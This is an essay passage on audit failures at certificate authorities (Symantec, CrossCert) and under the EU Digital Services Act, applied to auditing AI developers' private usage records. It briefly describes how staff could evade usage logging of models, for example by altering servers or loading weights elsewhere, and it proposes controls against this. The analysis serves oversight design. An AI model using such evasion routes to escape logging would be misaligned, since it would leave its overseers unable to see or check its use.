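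Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities. In September 2015, Google found certificates for its own domains in public logs. Symantec's staff had created them as tests. Symantec first counted 23 improper test certificates, but Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec's next count was above 2,600.

According to Symantec's explanation, which Mozilla reproduces, some quality assurance staff had access to old tools that let them obtain certificates without the usual review. The staff who should have checked requests also skipped steps when a colleague made the request. An AI developer could easily have both weaknesses.

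The audit report for December 2014 to November 2015 listed the test certificates, but by then Google had exposed them and Symantec had fired three employees. Symantec also acknowledged that it had failed to review system logs and to keep physical security records for seven years. It discovered and fixed both problems in January 2016, after the audit period. An examination of usage records would look for failures of both kinds. Mozilla's list of the violations does not show how long the logs had gone unread.

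Mozilla's bug report *Symantec* describes how, in January 2017, an outside researcher reported certificates issued to an organization called "test" in "test, Korea", with links to crt.sh, a site where anyone can search logged certificates. CrossCert, a Korean partner that could issue certificates on Symantec's behalf, had produced 127 test certificates. EY's Korean office had given CrossCert an unqualified WebTrust audit report for the year to June 30, 2016. Symantec pointed out that CrossCert had issued all 127 either before June 2012 or after June 2016, so that year's audit could not have found them.

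This is a fair defense of the audit, but it shows a limit of yearly reports. Without the public log, the certificates issued after June 2016 might have stayed hidden until the next report. The 2012 certificates had already gone unreported for years. After investigating CrossCert, Symantec (2017) concluded that the assertions of outside auditors "need far greater oversight than we previously expected". It ended the partner program and later refused further audits from EY's Brazilian office, citing the quality and lateness of its work.

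Other partners had not supplied required audits at all. Symantec's own auditor, KPMG, had concentrated on the reports Symantec received and the opinions in them. In an answer to browser makers, Symantec admitted that it and KPMG had "failed to note that we were missing some of the required audits". To find the missing audits, KPMG would have needed to start with a list of the partners and look for a report from each. An accountant examining a developer's usage records would face the same task with the cloud companies that run the developer's models.

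Browser makers agreed to withdraw trust from Symantec in stages because so many websites used its certificates. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, Firefox would start rejecting certificates issued before June 2016 in May 2018 and take a further step in October. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, in 2017. Withdrawing trust therefore worked even against a large firm, but websites had time to switch to another authority. Customers who have built products on one developer's models may find it harder to switch.

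### Certificate Transparency

Google's engineers designed Certificate Transparency after an attacker obtained false certificates for Google from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, in 2011. It works in four steps:

1. The authority sends a new certificate to public logs that several organizations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate.
3. The website presents the timestamps along with the certificate, and the browser rejects the certificate if they are missing.
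4. Anyone can search the logs, so a website's owner can look for certificates that it never requested.

The logs use a tree of hashes, related to the hash chain, so outsiders can check that nobody has removed an entry. The PKI Consortium (2016), an industry body, described the system as effective for monitoring all certificates, but this was premature because most authorities could still issue certificates without logging them. Chrome began requiring Symantec to log all new certificates in June 2016 and extended the rule to every authority in April 2018. An authority can still sign a certificate in secret, but Chrome will not accept it.

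Certificate Transparency logs exposed the certificates Symantec had issued for Google domains and helped outsiders find CrossCert's. No auditor had reported either case first. The logs do not catch everything, though. In the WoSign case, GitHub's security team reported the problem, and a scan of websites found the certificate that was missing from WoSign's database.

An AI developer could build a private version of step 3. Its model servers would answer only requests that carry a receipt from a usage log run by separate administrators. An engineer could then avoid the log only by altering the server or loading the weights elsewhere. This would be a stronger control than software that answers a request first and logs it afterward.

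But a browser works as a check because the authority does not control it. At an AI developer, one company would run both the model server and the log, so the auditor would have to examine the server's software and every change to it. If a cloud company hosted the models, it could check the receipts instead, outside the developer's control.

Outsiders also could not play the part that GitHub and Google played. GitHub knew which certificates it had requested, but no outsider knows which sessions a chief executive held. Published hashes of the usage records would not reveal an unlogged session. Staff could help a little if the developer sent each employee a monthly list of their recorded sessions, because they might spot one that somebody else had held under their name. People hiding their own sessions would have no reason to report them missing.

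### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor assesses whether the company complied with the act, and the company publishes the report. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the audit rules and requires reasonable assurance. Some reports are structured like an assertion-based examination. For example, Google's (2025) audit report for the Google Play app store presents management's own determinations before the accountants' report.

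The auditor's conclusion on each obligation can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" means that the company complied but the auditor has suggestions, so it is more favorable than an accountant's qualified opinion. The act has no separate category for a company that met most of an obligation but materially failed one part.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. It gives the overall opinions as percentages, which correspond to the following counts.

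| Round | Reports | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No overall opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| 2025 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 2 |

The many negative results look worse than they are, because one failed obligation is usually enough for a negative overall opinion. Among conclusions on individual obligations, the positive share rose from 72% to 79%, "positive with comments" fell from 17% to 15%, and the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. These shares add up to 100%, so they leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no conclusion and can improve when an auditor stops giving conclusions on a company's worst problems. KPMG also audits platforms, so it has an interest in how well the system appears to work.

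There is no full count for the 2026 round yet, and some companies had not published their reports by December 1. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) surveyed those available on that date. Pornhub had again refused to check the age of every visitor. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the company's reasons and found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. This shows that an auditor can make an unwelcome finding, keep the client for at least another year, and make the same finding again.

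### Researchers' criticisms and the auditors' reasons

The act's wording is often vague, and the platforms have defined much of it themselves. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY, in its report on Facebook, mostly copied the law's text as the audit criteria and added Meta's definitions where Meta had any. Meta defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours, and "frequently" posting illegal content as seven or more violations in a year. Holznagel found no place where EY gave its own interpretation of the law or explained why one of Meta's definitions was inadequate.

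EY had agreed with Meta in advance that it would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Such an agreement lets the audited company decide how strict its audit will be, though it makes some sense because accountants are not judges and two of them might interpret "frequently" differently. Criteria for usage records can avoid the problem by setting numerical thresholds, which the independent directors can reject if they are too lenient.

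Holznagel also criticized the testing. For one obligation, EY inspected a single submission through Facebook's reporting tool to confirm that the sender received a receipt. An auditor could instead have sent many reports of illegal content and watched what Facebook did with each. Campaign groups found that Facebook's option for a feed without profiling did not stay switched on, but EY did not mention this as a problem in its report. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on the design or operation of the platform's algorithms, on the grounds that algorithms have inherent limitations and may not work as intended. An auditor of AI review software could decline for the same reason, so the engagement terms should include tests of that software.

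The most serious gaps are in areas the European Commission is already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. EY said the Commission's investigation might produce significant contrary evidence, so EY could not be sure it had enough evidence. An industry group, the European Contact Group, had advised auditors to take this approach in many cases.

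Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no such exception and that these are the areas where regulators most need an independent check. His argument is stronger, because an auditor can report on the evidence it has and disclose that a regulator may hold more. FTI did give conclusions on X's obligations while the Commission was investigating them. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) suggests that the other firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Similar caution could affect an audit of OpenAI's usage records while California's lawsuit continues.

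FTI's first report found that X had failed to assess properly how its recommendation system, advertising and content moderation affected risks to the public. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these points, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law, and replaced FTI with BDO for the second round. BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, gave no conclusions on matters under investigation. KPMG's analysis shows only positive or "positive with comments" conclusions on individual obligations for X that year, although BDO's overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations.

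Albert calls X's change of auditor conspicuous, but the act does not require a company to keep the same auditor, and X may have had other reasons. Only two of the 19 companies with reports in both rounds changed auditors.

The act requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments and show them to regulators on request. Most platforms received a positive conclusion on this duty, since it is one of the easier ones to audit. In its report on X, FTI gave no conclusion because it could not verify that X had kept the documents or had even created them.

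### Enforcement and scope under the act

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over advertising transparency and misleading verification badges. It later fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million, according to Scott and Jahangir. But the Commission relies on its own legal findings, so a negative audit does not lead directly to a penalty. Nineteen platforms received negative overall opinions in 2025, and by the following January the Commission had fined only one company.

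Companies have also narrowed what they report on. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), X left its AI chatbot Grok out of three yearly risk reports, although users could reach it within X. These were X's own risk reports, not audits, but an auditor who checks a report's contents may not ask which products are missing.

OpenAI will soon go through these audits. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI must meet the extra obligations from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The first audit report will probably appear in 2028. It will cover ChatGPT as a public service in the EU and is unlikely to address how staff use unreleased models.

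### Applying both cases to private usage records

| Question | Certificate authorities | Large online platforms | AI developers' usage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | Accountants, using rules on which authorities and browser makers vote | EU lawmakers, though platforms define many of the terms | The developer, until an expert body writes common criteria |
| Who can punish a bad report? | Browser makers, by rejecting certificates | The European Commission, after its own investigation | Directors or contract partners, and regulators in some cases |
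| Can outsiders check the records? | Yes, since Certificate Transparency | Partly, by testing the platform | No |

Usage records are in the weakest position on all three questions. The criteria are the easiest to improve, because a developer could give the report's readers a vote on them, as browser makers have in the CA/Browser Forum. Those readers might include large customers, governments and security researchers.

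A substitute for the browser makers' power is harder to find. A government that buys a developer's models could refuse to renew its contract after an adverse opinion, but it might depend on the models too much to do so. Browser makers could reject WoSign because websites had dozens of other certificate authorities to choose from, but few developers build frontier models.

Usage records are private, so outsiders cannot check them the way GitHub, Google and independent researchers checked certificates. The auditor would have to rely on comparing the records with the model servers' counts and on planted test sessions, which cannot fully replace outside checks. In both the WoSign and Symantec cases, outsiders found important problems before the auditors did, even though the auditors had access to the companies' internal records. An auditor of usage records should therefore expect no later correction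 from the public, and should test for missing entries more heavily than WebTrust auditors did.

Developers also should not decide which auditors are acceptable. Symantec dropped an audit office over poor work, while X dropped a firm that had criticized it, and a reader who saw only the change of auditor could not have told the two cases apart. Mozilla's ban on EY Hong Kong was more credible because Mozilla relied on the reports and did not pay for them. A government customer could likewise keep a list of audit offices whose reports on usage records it no longer accepts.
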